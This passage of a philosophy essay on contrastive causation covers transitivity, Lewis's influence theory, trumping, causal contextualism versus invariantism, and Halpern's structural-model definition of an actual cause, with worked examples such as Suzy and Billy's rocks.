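The complaint is partly fair, because a pair of stories with different facts can't show that the conversation alone makes a difference. But it doesn't affect differential transitivity, which is a claim about the relation with all its places filled in. Although the original dog was very unlikely to bite off anyone's head, the bomb would have stayed intact if the dog had done so. The complaint doesn't apply to the train example, because the switch has the same three settings whoever is talking about it.

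Montminy and Russo take the original dog story to be a genuine counterexample to transitivity. They hold that causation is transitive if causing means passing on energy or some other conserved quantity, but need not be if causing means making a difference, since a difference at one link can fail to make a difference further on. They also answer Schaffer's worry that without transitivity there would be no causal histories, arguing that the bite is still part of the history of the explosion because it caused something that caused the explosion.

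Lewis instead accepted the odd conclusion. He described these cases as a contest in which Black makes a move, and Red counters it and wins by doing so. He concluded that Black's move caused Red's victory. He admitted some ambivalence about this, which he attributed to confusions such as mixing up what caused this victory with what generally helps Black to win. He pointed out that historians trace chains of causes and conclude, without further argument, that the beginning of the chain caused the end.

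An attraction of Schaffer's position is that it preserves both the inference and the intuition about the dog. Ned Hall gives a harder case. A boulder rolls down a hill towards a hiker's head, and the hiker sees it, ducks, and survives. Suppose the contrasts are the boulder's staying put, the hiker's walking on upright, and the hiker's death. If the boulder had stayed put, the hiker would have walked on. If the hiker had walked on instead of ducking, the boulder would have killed him. Both links are therefore true on Schaffer's rough condition, and they share the middle contrast, "walking on". But if the boulder had stayed put, the hiker would not have died.

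Lewis's paper contains the logic behind this. "If P, it would be that Q" and "if Q, it would be that R" do not together imply "if P, it would be that R". The inference is valid only if the second premise is "if both P and Q, it would be that R". That premise is false in the boulder case, since a hiker who walks on past a stationary boulder comes to no harm. In a structural model, the boulder would affect the hiker's survival by two routes, because it threatens his head and makes him duck.

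A defender of differential transitivity can say that "walking on" names two alternatives here, walking on beneath a falling boulder and walking on along a quiet path. Davidson individuated events by their causes and effects, and these two would have had very different effects. The middle contrast then shifts between the two links, so the example doesn't refute the principle. But we can no longer see the shift in the wording. To find out whether the contrast is the same in both links, we have to know what would have happened in each case, and once we know that, we hardly need the principle to decide whether the boulder saved the hiker.

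### One contrast or many alterations

Lewis developed the theory in *Causation as Influence* partly to deal with preemption. It begins from the idea of an alteration, a version of an event, or a close substitute for it, specified down to its exact time and manner. A window's breaking a second later, or from a heavier rock, is an alteration of its breaking. To find out whether C influences E, we take a good number of alterations of C that are not too far-fetched, including the one that actually occurred, and ask what each would have led to:

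$$C_1 \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} E_1, \qquad C_2 \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} E_2, \qquad \ldots$$

C influences E if different alterations of C would result in alterations of E that are not all the same. So how, when and whether E occurs can depend on how, when and whether C occurs. C causes E if a chain of influence leads from C to E.

This handles the case in which Suzy's rock reaches the glass before Billy's. If she had thrown a heavier rock, thrown a little sooner, or aimed elsewhere, the glass would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made little difference to how the glass shattered, because his rock arrived too late to touch it.

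Lewis's theory of influence gives a single answer about the train. The setting of the switch influenced the arrival, and so was a cause of it, because each setting has a different outcome. It would be a cause even without the broken track, since the express would have brought the passengers in sooner. Lewis and Schaffer use the same information, a list of what would have happened under each setting. Lewis asks whether the outcomes vary, while Schaffer compares particular entries on the list. Schaffer can therefore distinguish causing the passengers to arrive from causing them to arrive slowly, but Lewis's definition does not separate the two.

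The distinction also matters for causes that make only a small difference. Lewis noticed that if a victim took poison on a full stomach, the poison might act more slowly, so that his dinner influenced his death. Even a distant planet pulls very slightly on Suzy's rock and so influences how the glass shatters. Lewis replied that influence comes in degrees and that people may ignore negligible amounts, as they call a box empty when there is a little dust inside. Schaffer can handle the dinner without setting a threshold for negligible influence. Eating rather than fasting caused the victim to die at ten, say, rather than at nine, but it did not cause him to die rather than survive.

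Looking at many alterations does not remove the need to choose either, because the alterations must be "not too distant". Lewis borrows another example of McDermott's, in which a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a window, with a high, thick wall in between. The catch saved the window if we take seriously the possibility of a ball that clears the wall or breaks through it. Lewis says that we may or may not be in a mood to consider such balls relevant. Both Schaffer and Lewis need some way to decide which possibilities count. Schaffer would have the speaker name the alternative, while Lewis leaves it to the mood.

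### Preemption and trumping

Preemption is the strongest case for influence and the weakest for the four-place form. Consider the claim that Suzy's throwing a rock rather than keeping still caused the window to break rather than stay intact. If she had kept still, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so the claim is false by Schaffer's rough condition, though nearly everyone says that Suzy broke the window. Changing the contrast for the effect yields a true claim, that her throw caused the window to break when it did rather than a moment later. But that claim is about timing, and people who say that Suzy broke the window mean more than that she made it break sooner.

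Montminy and Russo note that their own condition would also need revising for such cases, but they set the cases aside because Schaffer's arguments don't depend on them. They also mention that Schaffer is open to a wider form with contrasts for events other than the cause and the effect. This would help, because a speaker could then replace Billy's throw with his keeping still as well, and in that comparison the breaking does depend on Suzy's throw. But replacing Billy's throw when the question is about Suzy's requires a reason, and the contrasts themselves don't provide one.

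The choice of contrast matters more in a related kind of case, which Schaffer called trumping in a paper published in 2000. Bernstein retells his example of two magicians in *A Closer Look at Trumping*. By a law of magic, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six in the evening, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer judged that Merlin's spell caused this and Morgana's did not, even though nothing cut Morgana's spell short in the way that Suzy's rock forestalled Billy's. Lewis preferred an example of van Fraassen's, in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer in any conflict, advance.

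Christopher Hitchcock analysed trumping from a contrastive point of view in 2011. As Fan and Wang (2015) summarize the analysis in *Paradigmatic Causation and Multitudes of Trumping*, he concluded that these cases are not simply preemption. Depending on the contrasts, they are cases either of overdetermination or of no redundancy at all. The soldiers show how this can be:

| What changes | What the soldiers do |
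|---|---|
| The major stays silent | advance |
| The sergeant stays silent | advance |
| The major shouts "Retreat!" | retreat |
| The sergeant shouts "Retreat!" | advance |

If the alternative to each order is silence, the two orders play the same causal role. Either would have been enough without the other, as when two rocks hit a window at the same instant. If the alternative is a different order, the soldiers' advancing rather than retreating depends on the major but not on the sergeant, so the major's order has no backup. Someone who thinks it obvious that the major caused the advance is probably comparing the major's order with a different order.

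This result is more satisfying than anything contrasts can offer about Suzy and Billy, though it may not settle every case. Bernstein imagines a safe that obeys the first lock command it receives each day. One remote control sends the command at six in the morning, another at noon, and at midnight the safe locks. The mechanism might select the morning command as soon as it arrives and switch off the noon command, which would be ordinary preemption. Or it might wait until midnight and check which command came first, which Bernstein argues is a kind of overdetermination. Both designs follow the same rule, so whatever the two remote controls had sent, the safe would have ended up the same way in each. If either command had been missing, for instance, the safe would still have locked because of the other. So no choice of contrasts for the two commands can distinguish the designs without considering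 the events in between.

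## Is the contrast part of what "causes" means?

Schaffer thinks that people are talking about the four-place relation when they say "caused", though the relation could be real even if they weren't. In one of his examples, an engineer inspects the site of a car crash and says that the poor road conditions caused the accident. A detective who wants to blame the drunk driver for the crash says that the road conditions didn't cause it. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that each remark seems acceptable in its own conversation. The dispute is about whether both can be true.

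A causal contextualist thinks they can, because the same sentence "c caused e" can be true in one conversation and false in another, although the facts are the same. Schaffer adds that the difference has to come from the word "caused", not from another context-sensitive part of the sentence. A causal invariantist thinks the conversation affects only whether the sentence is worth saying. On this view, the engineer is right and the detective has said something false, though perhaps useful. Lewis, an invariantist, asked what it is to be *one* of the causes of an event, and used the rules of conversation to explain why people mention some causes and not others.

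### The sentences in dispute

If John's friends are wondering whether he was brave enough to kiss Mary, "John's boldness caused him to kiss Mary" is a good thing to say. If they already know he is brave and are wondering why he chose Mary, the same sentence seems wrong, and they would rather hear about her sense of humor.

Schaffer also relies on two pairs of sentences that came up earlier as puzzles about events:

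- "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve awkwardly" is acceptable, but "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve" is not.
- "Socrates's drinking HEMLOCK at dusk caused his death" is acceptable, but "Socrates's drinking hemlock at DUSK caused his death" is not.

If "caused" stood only for a relation between two events, the sentences in a pair should be both true or both false. Schaffer explains the difference by saying that the wording or the stress brings different contrasts to mind. For stress, he can draw on Mats Rooth's standard theory in linguistics, on which a stressed phrase calls up a set of alternatives to it. The same happens with effects. It sounds wrong to say that the hemlock caused Socrates's death AT DAWN, as if he would otherwise have died at some other hour that night. But the sentence is fine if the speakers are comparing his death at dawn with a death in extreme old age.

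The pairs are only indirect evidence for contextualism, because the sentences in a pair differ in wording or stress, and contextualism is about the same sentence used in two conversations. Schaffer uses the pairs to show what kind of thing varies.

### Can the rules of conversation explain the data?

Invariantists usually draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners expect speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, so a remark that seems to break one of these rules conveys more than its words mean. If a referee praises only the handwriting of a candidate for a philosophy job, readers conclude that she is a poor philosopher. "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve" may likewise be true but irrelevant. Schaffer complains that no invariantist he knows of has worked out such an explanation, and he gives three reasons to doubt that anyone can.

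Irrelevant truths don't feel false. In a story by Kierkegaard, a madman says "Bang! The earth is round!" at every turn, and his listeners find the remark pointless, but nobody is inclined to reject it. People do want to reject "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve."

Forest rangers who blame lightning for a fire will also say that the oxygen in the air did *not* cause it. If their only objection to calling oxygen a cause were that it is irrelevant, they would have no reason to deny that it is one, since the denial would be just as irrelevant and also false. When a madman says, irrelevantly, that the earth is round, nobody answers that it isn't.

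Finally, a speaker can cancel a Gricean hint. The referee can add, "but I don't mean to suggest that she is a poor philosopher". But adding "I don't mean to suggest that it was the only factor" doesn't make the sentence about McEnroe's tension and his serve any more acceptable.

The argument from cancellation is the weakest of the three because it works only if Schaffer has canceled the right implicature. Montminy and Russo cancel a different one. A speaker can say that Socrates's drinking hemlock at a particular HOUR caused his death, then add without contradiction that drinking it at any other hour would also have killed him. Montminy and Russo admit that this doesn't count against contextualism either, since speakers can change the contrast halfway through a remark. The argument from denials is much harder to answer, and it leads them to give up the Gricean explanation of the stress cases.

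### Contrasts, defaults or models

If the conversation can change whether a causal sentence is true, some feature of the conversation must explain the change. Schaffer thinks it is the contrasts. Others, including Peter Menzies, Ned Hall and Hitchcock, have proposed the defaults, the states that people regard as normal for the system. Another proposal is that causal claims are true only relative to a structural model.

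Schaffer argues that relativity to defaults includes relativity to models, which includes relativity to contrasts. In Halpern's models, every variable has a range of at least two values, so choosing a model means choosing contrasts for every event in it. Adding a list of normal values to the model gives the defaults. Contrasts for the cause and the effect are enough for all of the examples above, so Schaffer sees no need for the rest. He also doubts that the rest is up to the speakers, because once someone has fixed the variables and their ranges, there is a right set of equations, and choosing another set is a mistake.

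He also gives reasons that don't depend on how sentences sound. People use causes to bring things about, and James Woodward has pointed out that anyone who manipulates a cause changes it from one state to another specific state. What happens to the effect depends on which state the cause is changed to.

This is a good argument for preferring the weakest proposal that works, but only for the cases Schaffer considers. He grants in a note that Hall has a promising case for defaults, because defaults can distinguish two kinds of causal structure that ordinary models represent identically.

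### The invariantist reply

Steglich-Petersen (2016), in *A Reply to Céspedes' Defense of Causal Contrastivism*, restates an objection to the four-place truth condition that he first published in 2012. On a contrastive account, the claim that Susan's throwing a rock rather than walking away caused the window to shatter is true if the window would have survived had she walked away. It does not matter whether she would have walked away if she had not thrown the rock. But Steglich-Petersen finds it contradictory to make this claim and add that, without the rock, she would have thrown a brick instead of walking away. He concludes that "A rather than A* caused B" implies that A* would have happened if A had not.

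Céspedes had denied this in 2015, using the case of a kleptomaniac who steals a bicycle but would otherwise have stolen some other large object. Céspedes thinks the kleptomaniac's stealing the bicycle rather than buying it still caused her arrest. Steglich-Petersen disagrees. He even holds that the plain claim "her stealing the bicycle caused her arrest" is strictly speaking false, since she would have been arrested anyway. That is a lot to accept for the sake of the principle. Legal practice also seems to support Céspedes. The owners of a ship, the *Empire Jamaica*, sent it to sea without properly licensed officers, and it later had a collision. The relevant legal comparison was with lawful conduct, whether or not the owners would have behaved lawfully. Steglich-Petersen may be mistaking surprise for contradiction, because people who name an alternative usually regard it as likely. He accepts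 that his argument isn't enough on its own, and he pairs it with a two-place account of what "rather than" sentences mean.

The condition that Montminy and Russo applied to the dog bite is a truth condition for plain sentences, the ones without a "rather than". Let c and e be distinct events that both happened. Then, roughly,

$$c \text{ causes } e \iff \exists c^* \exists e^* \big[\, c^* \text{ is a relevant alteration of } c \;\wedge\; (O(c^*) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O(e^*)) \;\wedge\; e^* \not\approx e \,\big],$$

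where $O(x)$ means that $x$ occurs and $\not\approx$ means "is significantly different from". An alteration here, unlike one of Lewis's, is always an alternative that did not happen. Suppose Assassin puts 10 mg of poison in Victim's coffee. Leaving the poison out altogether is a relevant alteration, and so are 9 mg, 8 mg and everything in between, and so is putting it in slightly earlier or later. Other alterations are relevant because some norm calls for them, such as a gardener's watering the plants. These norms reflect human interests, but general ones applied to the case at hand, so relevance doesn't change with the conversation.

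This is much closer to Schaffer's view than it looks, because the middle clause is his rough condition for "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". For Montminy and Russo, "c caused e" means that *some* relevant comparison makes a significant difference, while for Schaffer it means that *the comparison under discussion* does. The two views disagree when a relevant alternative would have changed the outcome but the alternative people are talking about would not have.

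In Montminy and Russo's case, Assassin considers using 10 mg of poison but uses 5 mg, and either dose would have killed Victim. The speakers are discussing only these two doses, and someone remarks that it would be nice if Victim were still alive. The contrasts are then 10 mg for the cause and survival for the effect, so Schaffer should allow the speakers to say truly, "Assassin's putting 5 mg of poison in the coffee was not a cause of Victim's death." Nobody would say that, and this seems to me the best objection to Schaffer's account of plain sentences. The denial becomes tolerable with stress, as in "It wasn't his putting in FIVE milligrams that killed Victim." So it appears that stress can override the obvious comparison with no poison at all, but a change of topic can't.

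They also doubt that wording selects contrasts as Schaffer describes. "Assassin's poisoning of the coffee caused Victim's painful death" seems true. But if "awkward serve" suggests a graceful serve as the alternative, "painful death" should suggest a painless death. The sentence would then be false, because without the poison Victim would not have died. Schaffer could answer that everyone expected McEnroe to serve and nobody expected Victim to die. But then the contrasts come from expectations, and the wording is only a clue to those expectations.

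They hold that "to serve" names a fact and not an event, and that the McEnroe sentences contrast less when both name events, as in "McEnroe's tension caused his awkward serve" and "McEnroe's tension caused his serve". They consider both borderline, because it is vague whether a graceful serve would have been significantly different. They think the second sounds worse because speakers normally presuppose that the feature mentioned in the cause mattered to the feature mentioned in the effect. In an example from Ernest Sosa, if a gunshot kills someone and the shot was a loud noise, then a loud noise killed the victim. It is odd to say so, because the victim would have died even if the shot had been silenced.

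Invariantists could avoid these steps by counting the serve and the awkward serve as two events, but Montminy and Russo reject that option. Suppose the awkward serve disappointed the crowd, but a much more awkward one would have amused them, and an equally awkward right-handed one would have puzzled them. If events are counted this finely, the disappointment was caused by some moderately awkward left-handed serve, perhaps with further details, and not by the serve or the awkward serve. Most ordinary causal claims would then be false. McDonnell (2015), in *Transitivity and Proportionality in Causation*, also appeals to events, but uses a theory on which what counts as the same event in another possible world varies with context.

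The invariantist reply is strongest on stress. Stress makes "In the UK, driving on the right at NOON is illegal" and "A nugget of gold extracted at NOON has atomic number 79" sound false, though few people would conclude that "atomic number" has a hidden place for a contrast. The denials also sound right, as in "It isn't driving on the right at NOON that's illegal." Gricean implicature can't explain this. When all the students passed, "some students passed" is misleading, but it is still wrong to say that none did.

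Montminy and Russo instead appeal to what Kent Bach calls expansion, in which listeners understand a fuller version of the sentence than its words express. A parent who says "You're not going to die" about a scraped knee means "not from that". Similarly, "Socrates's drinking hemlock at DUSK caused his death" conveys that his drinking it at dusk, as opposed to some other time, caused his death. That is true only if drinking it at dusk caused his death and there is some other time at which drinking it would not have. There is no such time, so people reject the sentence and accept its denial.

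This answers Schaffer's argument from denials in the stress cases without any special assumption about causation. It doesn't obviously extend to the forest rangers, who stress nothing. Montminy and Russo say the rangers are looking for *the* cause of the fire and would accept that oxygen was *a* cause.

### Do the cases keep the facts fixed?

A good case for contextualism must change the conversational context while keeping the facts the same. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, describes two assassins, Captain and Assistant, who are trying to kill Victim. Captain yells "Fire!" and Assistant fires. Victim hears the order, ducks and survives. Hitchcock asked many colleagues whether the yell caused Victim to survive. Many had no clear view, and the rest split evenly.

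Northcott gets clearer answers by adding details. In the version with the crowd, the yell seems not to have caused the survival, because Victim would have escaped anyway. In the other version, the assassins are on a balcony with plenty of time, and Captain was about to give a silent signal when he yelled on impulse. Here the yell seems to have saved Victim. Steglich-Petersen had already objected, as Montminy and Russo do, that these details change the facts.

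The objection is right about Northcott's pair, but we can repair the test. Suppose Captain had two other options in a single story: he could have given the command silently, or called off the attack and given no command. In the slides for a talk titled *Contrastive Causation*, also the title of Schaffer's 2005 paper, the yell is a cause of survival when the contrast is a silent command but not when the contrast is no command. Asked whether the yell caused Victim to survive, Schaffer can therefore answer yes to someone who expected a silent command and no to someone who expected no command. Montminy and Russo have to answer yes to both, since one relevant alternative would have killed Victim.

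There is some evidence that people do shift. Hitchcock reports that colleagues who had clear views often reversed them when he told the details in a different order. Reordering a story doesn't change its facts. But this is an informal report, and the original story doesn't say whether Captain could have signaled silently, so his colleagues may have filled that in differently each time. (Montminy and Russo make a similar complaint about the train, since Schaffer doesn't say whether the switch had been at broken beforehand or could easily have been put there.)

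Hitchcock himself concludes instead that there are several causal relations and that it is not important which of them we call "causation". His reason is that everyone agrees about what would have happened if Captain had kept quiet, or if Victim had not ducked, and everyone agrees that Captain deserves no praise.

### Where would the contrasts come from?

If contrasts are part of what "caused" means, something in the language or the conversation has to supply them, and Schaffer admits that he can't say what. His best candidate is the question under discussion, which linguists already use to explain other features of conversation. A question amounts to a set of possible answers. If the only people around are John, Billy and Mary, "Who ate the cookies?" has eight possible answers. But a question provides only one set of alternatives, and the four-place relation needs two.

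Context sometimes provides no contrasts of the right kind. In one example, everyone knows that a king ate soup and died, and the only question is whether the two events are connected. Nobody is asking what else he might have eaten or what else might have happened to him, so neither contrast is available. Yet "The king's eating the soup caused his death" still makes sense. Schaffer suggests that causal claims might always raise the double question "What happened, and why?" The alternatives to dying could then include sleeping, and the alternatives to eating the soup could include pouring it down the drain. But he wants independent evidence that causal claims raise this question, and he isn't convinced that there is any.

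Montminy and Russo point out that Schaffer can't reply that *not eating the soup* comes to mind anyway. He explains that the rangers don't count oxygen as a cause because they take its presence for granted, and the speakers take the king's meal for granted too. The difference may be that oxygen, unlike a bowl of soup, is always there, but that would be a fact about what is normal, not about what the speakers have presupposed.

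The grammar of "caused" doesn't help Schaffer either. The word doesn't behave like "I". If Ann says "I'm thirsty", other people report that *she* is thirsty, but the detective can report the engineer's claim about the road in the engineer's own words. And if the sentence had a hidden slot for a contrast, a phrase elsewhere in the sentence should be able to control it. The claim about the switch and the passengers should then be good English with "Rather than any other setting" at the start, but Schaffer thinks it isn't.

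He ends with three claims that can't all be true: the variation in causal talk comes either from rules of conversation or from meaning, it doesn't come from rules of conversation, and it doesn't come from meaning. He hopes the third is false and concedes that nobody on either side has a decent account yet.

### Which contrasts are admissible?

Julian Reiss objects that contrasts are no use without a theory of which ones are allowed. The slides give the example of a speaker who ate a full English breakfast and is now giving a talk. If the speaker had eaten poisoned porridge instead, there would have been no talk, so the breakfast, rather than the porridge, caused the talk. Few people would say that the breakfast caused the talk, but the four-place form does not exclude that claim.

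On Reiss's account, the context decides what is admissible. It has five parts: the beliefs, desires and opportunities of the people in the story, and the presuppositions and norms of whoever is analyzing it. Let $X$ be a context, let $f(X)$ be the alternative to the cause that it selects, and let $g(X)$ be the alternative to the effect. Then

$$\text{in } X,\ c \text{ causes } e \iff O(f(X)) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O(g(X)).$$

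Since $X$ already fixes both contrasts, a causal claim need not mention them, and causation relates three things: a cause, an effect and a context. *Contextualising Causation Part II* (Reiss 2013) develops this view of contrastive theories for a general philosophical readership.

The demand for a theory of admissibility is fair, but the charge of redundancy is less convincing. By Reiss's own definition, two contexts that select the same contrasts always lead to the same verdict, however much they differ otherwise, so context affects the verdict only by selecting the contrasts. Reiss also doesn't spell out $f$ and $g$, and the king's soup example suggests that this would be hard.

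The slides contain another problem that admissible contrasts would not solve. An assassin's bullet makes someone die sooner, and people say it caused the death. Good medical care makes someone die later, and people say it prevented the death. Both actions change when the person dies, compared with some alternative. A doctor who induces labor makes a birth happen sooner, yet people don't usually say the doctor caused the birth. Whether people say "caused", "prevented" or neither seems to depend partly on whether they welcome the change.

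### The word and the relation

Most of these objections are about sentences, and Bebb (2021), in *Demarcating Contextualism and Contrastivism*, argues that philosophers have been too quick to treat contextualism and contrastivism as one subject. Schaffer hardly mentioned contextualism in his 2005 paper, but he later presented the same account as a version of it in "Causal Contextualism", which Bebb thinks was a mistake.

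Bebb's test is whether causation can be a natural relation, one that holds or doesn't regardless of what anyone believes, wants or is talking about. "The lightning rather than no lightning caused the fire rather than no fire" states both contrasts, so it has the same truth value in every conversation. A contrastivist can therefore say that causation is a natural relation with four places, and that conversation only helps listeners fill in the places a sentence leaves out. Menzies's contextualism adds no places to the relation. On his view, context helps settle whether c caused e at all, and he calls the idea that causation is a natural relation a "philosopher's myth".

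This is partly a matter of labels, because Schaffer's account of plain sentences fits his own definition of contextualism. But it shows what each objection applies to. The objections from the king's soup, the painful death and the 5 mg dose all concern how a plain sentence gets its contrasts, so someone could accept all three and still believe in the four-place relation.

Montminy and Russo say that causation is a two-place relation and that whether c caused e is a fact that doesn't depend on any conversation. But on their account, which alterations are relevant depends on human norms and expectations, so their relation doesn't meet Bebb's standard for a natural relation. Schaffer's four-place relation does meet it, at least if the facts about what would have happened don't depend on us.

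## Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Given a structural model of a situation and a context, meaning the values that come from outside the model, Joseph Halpern's definition determines which events in the model caused which others. It doesn't require anyone to name a contrast. In their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe theories of this kind as guides for cases in which people know almost everything else, including what else happened and how one event can depend on another.

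Halpern and Judea Pearl published the original definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015, and this version is the shortest of the three. He prefers the modified version, according to *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023).

Let $M$ be a model and $\vec{u}$ a context. An arrow over a letter marks a list, so $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ is short for "$X_1 = x_1$ and $X_2 = x_2$" and so on. A cause always has this form. The effect, $\varphi$, can be any statement built from the values of variables with "and", "or" and "not". The sign $\models$ means that the statement on its right is true in the model and context on its left. For $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ to count as an actual cause of $\varphi$, given this model and context, three conditions have to hold:

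- **AC1:** $(M, \vec{u}) \models (\vec{X} = \vec{x}) \wedge \varphi$.
- **AC2:** $(M, \vec{u}) \models [\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}, \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi$, for some other setting $\vec{x}'$ of $\vec{X}$ and some set of variables $\vec{W}$ whose actual values are $\vec{w}$.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both happened. AC3 requires that the cause have no unnecessary parts. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also pass the other two conditions, but AC3 rules out that combination because the sneeze is unnecessary.

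AC2, the central condition, holds if the model's equations imply that the effect would not have occurred had the cause taken some other value while some set of variables, possibly none, was frozen at their actual values. Freezing a variable is an intervention, so it overrides that variable's equation even when the change to the cause would otherwise have altered it. Halpern calls the alternative setting, together with the frozen variables and their values, a witness.

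When nothing needs to be frozen, AC2 is the but-for test, so if an effect depends counterfactually on the value of a single variable, that value is a cause of it. Freezing matters when the but-for test fails.

### Suzy's rock and Billy's rock

Preemption is one of those cases. Suzy and Billy both throw accurately, Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's would have done the job a moment later. Halpern has them throwing at a bottle instead of a window. Let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and let $BS$ be 1 if the bottle shatters. The simplest equation, $BS = \max(ST, BT)$, treats the two children exactly alike, so no definition could pick out Suzy on the basis of that model. Halpern and Pearl's solution was to add the difference that people would mention if someone asked them why it was Suzy. Her rock hit the bottle and his did not. Let $SH$ be 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle,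 and let $BH$ be 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. Then

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = \min(BT,\, 1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

| Change | Frozen | $SH$ | $BH$ | $BS$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | $BH$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | anything | 1 | 0 | 1 |

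The third row is a witness for Suzy's throw. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Billy's throw has no witness, because whichever facts we hold fixed, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle and shatters it with or without his throw.

The other version of the story, in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not, needs no extra variables. Billy did not throw, so we freeze $BT$ at 0, and then the breaking depends on Suzy's throw.

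Schaffer's contrasts gave no reason to change what Billy does when the question is about Suzy. Halpern's rule supplies a principle, because it lets us hold only facts fixed. We can therefore hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, but not that Billy kept still, since he actually threw. The resulting contrast world is odd, because in it Billy throws straight at an intact bottle, nothing gets in the way, and his rock doesn't hit it.

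### A fire with two sources

An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns. Let $L$, $MD$ and $FF$ stand for the lightning, the dropped match and the forest fire, each equal to 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start the fire, then $FF = \max(L, MD)$, and the fire is overdetermined.

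Without the lightning, the match would still burn the forest, whether or not we hold the match fixed. So the lightning alone is not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is the match. Removing both prevents the fire, so together they satisfy AC2. They also satisfy AC3, because neither satisfies AC2 alone. The cause of the fire is therefore $L = 1 \wedge MD = 1$, and Halpern calls each conjunct "part of a cause".

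Most people would call the arsonist's match a cause of the fire. Halpern's answer is that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of causes in his definition. According to McAreavey and Liu, he later suggested reading "actual cause" as "complete cause" and calling each part simply a cause. The distinction between causes and their parts separates this case from one in which the wood is so wet that the fire needs both sources. The equation would then be $FF = \min(L, MD)$, and each source would be a cause by itself, as the but-for test implies. Halpern's older definitions did not distinguish the two situations, because they counted the lightning and the match as causes in both.

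In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, A is a cause and B is not even part of one, since A's share alone was enough and B's was not. Halpern grants that the law would typically seek to hold B partly responsible in this last case. He would handle this with a separate theory of degrees of blame, which also takes account of what each company knew.

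### Why the definition changed

The original and updated definitions let the variables in $\vec{W}$ take values that they did not actually have. In the fire example, we can suppose that nobody dropped the match, and then the fire depends on the lightning. But we can also suppose that Suzy kept still, and then the bottle's shattering depends on Billy's throw. To rule out such cases, the original definition added a condition. With the cause in place and $\vec{W}$ at its new values, the effect must still occur even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test, because if Suzy keeps still, Billy throws, and $BH$ is returned to its actual value of 0, the bottle does not shatter.

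In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which the original condition was too weak. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, said its limits on what one could suppose were too loose. In the case, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, C does, and the prisoner dies. On the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because if B had shot and C had not, the death would have depended on A. The 2005 update required the effect to still occur, with the cause in place, even if we make only *some* of the supposed changes. If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives although A loaded the gun, so A's act is no longer a cause.

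The modified definition holds every variable in $\vec{W}$ at its actual value. If the cause also keeps its actual value, the effect must occur, so the extra condition is unnecessary. In the prisoner example, C's shot kills the prisoner whatever A does, and holding variables at their actual values can't change that.

The change also removed some strange results. Suppose that one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. On the older definitions, each of the winner's 17 supporters was a cause of the victory, and the two opposing voters were not. But if a third candidate stood and got no votes, the two opposing voters became causes too, because if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, one opposing voter doing the same would have produced a tie. On the modified definition, any eight of the winner's supporters together are a cause, and the two opposing voters are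 not part of any cause.

Everything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones, so the modification can rule out causes but not add them. It also makes causes easier to compute. Checking whether the value of one variable is a cause is now NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Under the original definition, it was in a class of problems that is probably harder.

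### Where the contrasts are

AC2 contrasts the cause with an alternative setting $\vec{x}'$, but this alternative only has to exist and can be any value in the variable's range. The contrast for the effect is $\neg\varphi$, meaning that the effect doesn't happen.

With Schaffer's train switch, the broken setting gives

$$(M, \vec{u}) \models [S \leftarrow 0]\,\neg(A = 1 \vee A = 2),$$

so the local setting is a cause of the passengers' arriving. Someone who expected the express, and who would deny that the local setting got the passengers to the station, is wrong according to the definition as long as the model includes the broken track.

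Users can still express part of a contrast through their choice of effect. The local setting is also a cause of $A = 1$, the slow arrival, and for this effect either the express or the broken track can serve as the witness. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that being a cause of "B or B′" is not the same as being a cause of B or a cause of B′. For example, if we remove the broken track from the train model, the local setting is still a cause of "slow arrival" but no longer a cause of "slow or fast arrival".

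The definition provides no similar way to choose the alternative to the cause. To ask about "local rather than express", the modeler has to delete "broken" from the range of $S$ and so pretend that the switch has no such setting.

### Schaffer's claim in Halpern's notation

It is easy to write Schaffer's four-place claim in a structural model. Let $\vec{x}'$ be the named alternative to the cause and $\psi$ the named alternative to the effect, where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ cannot both be true. Then "$\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ rather than $\vec{x}'$ causes $\varphi$ rather than $\psi$" is true, by his rough condition, when

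$$(M, \vec{u}) \models (\vec{X} = \vec{x}) \wedge \varphi \wedge [\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\psi.$$

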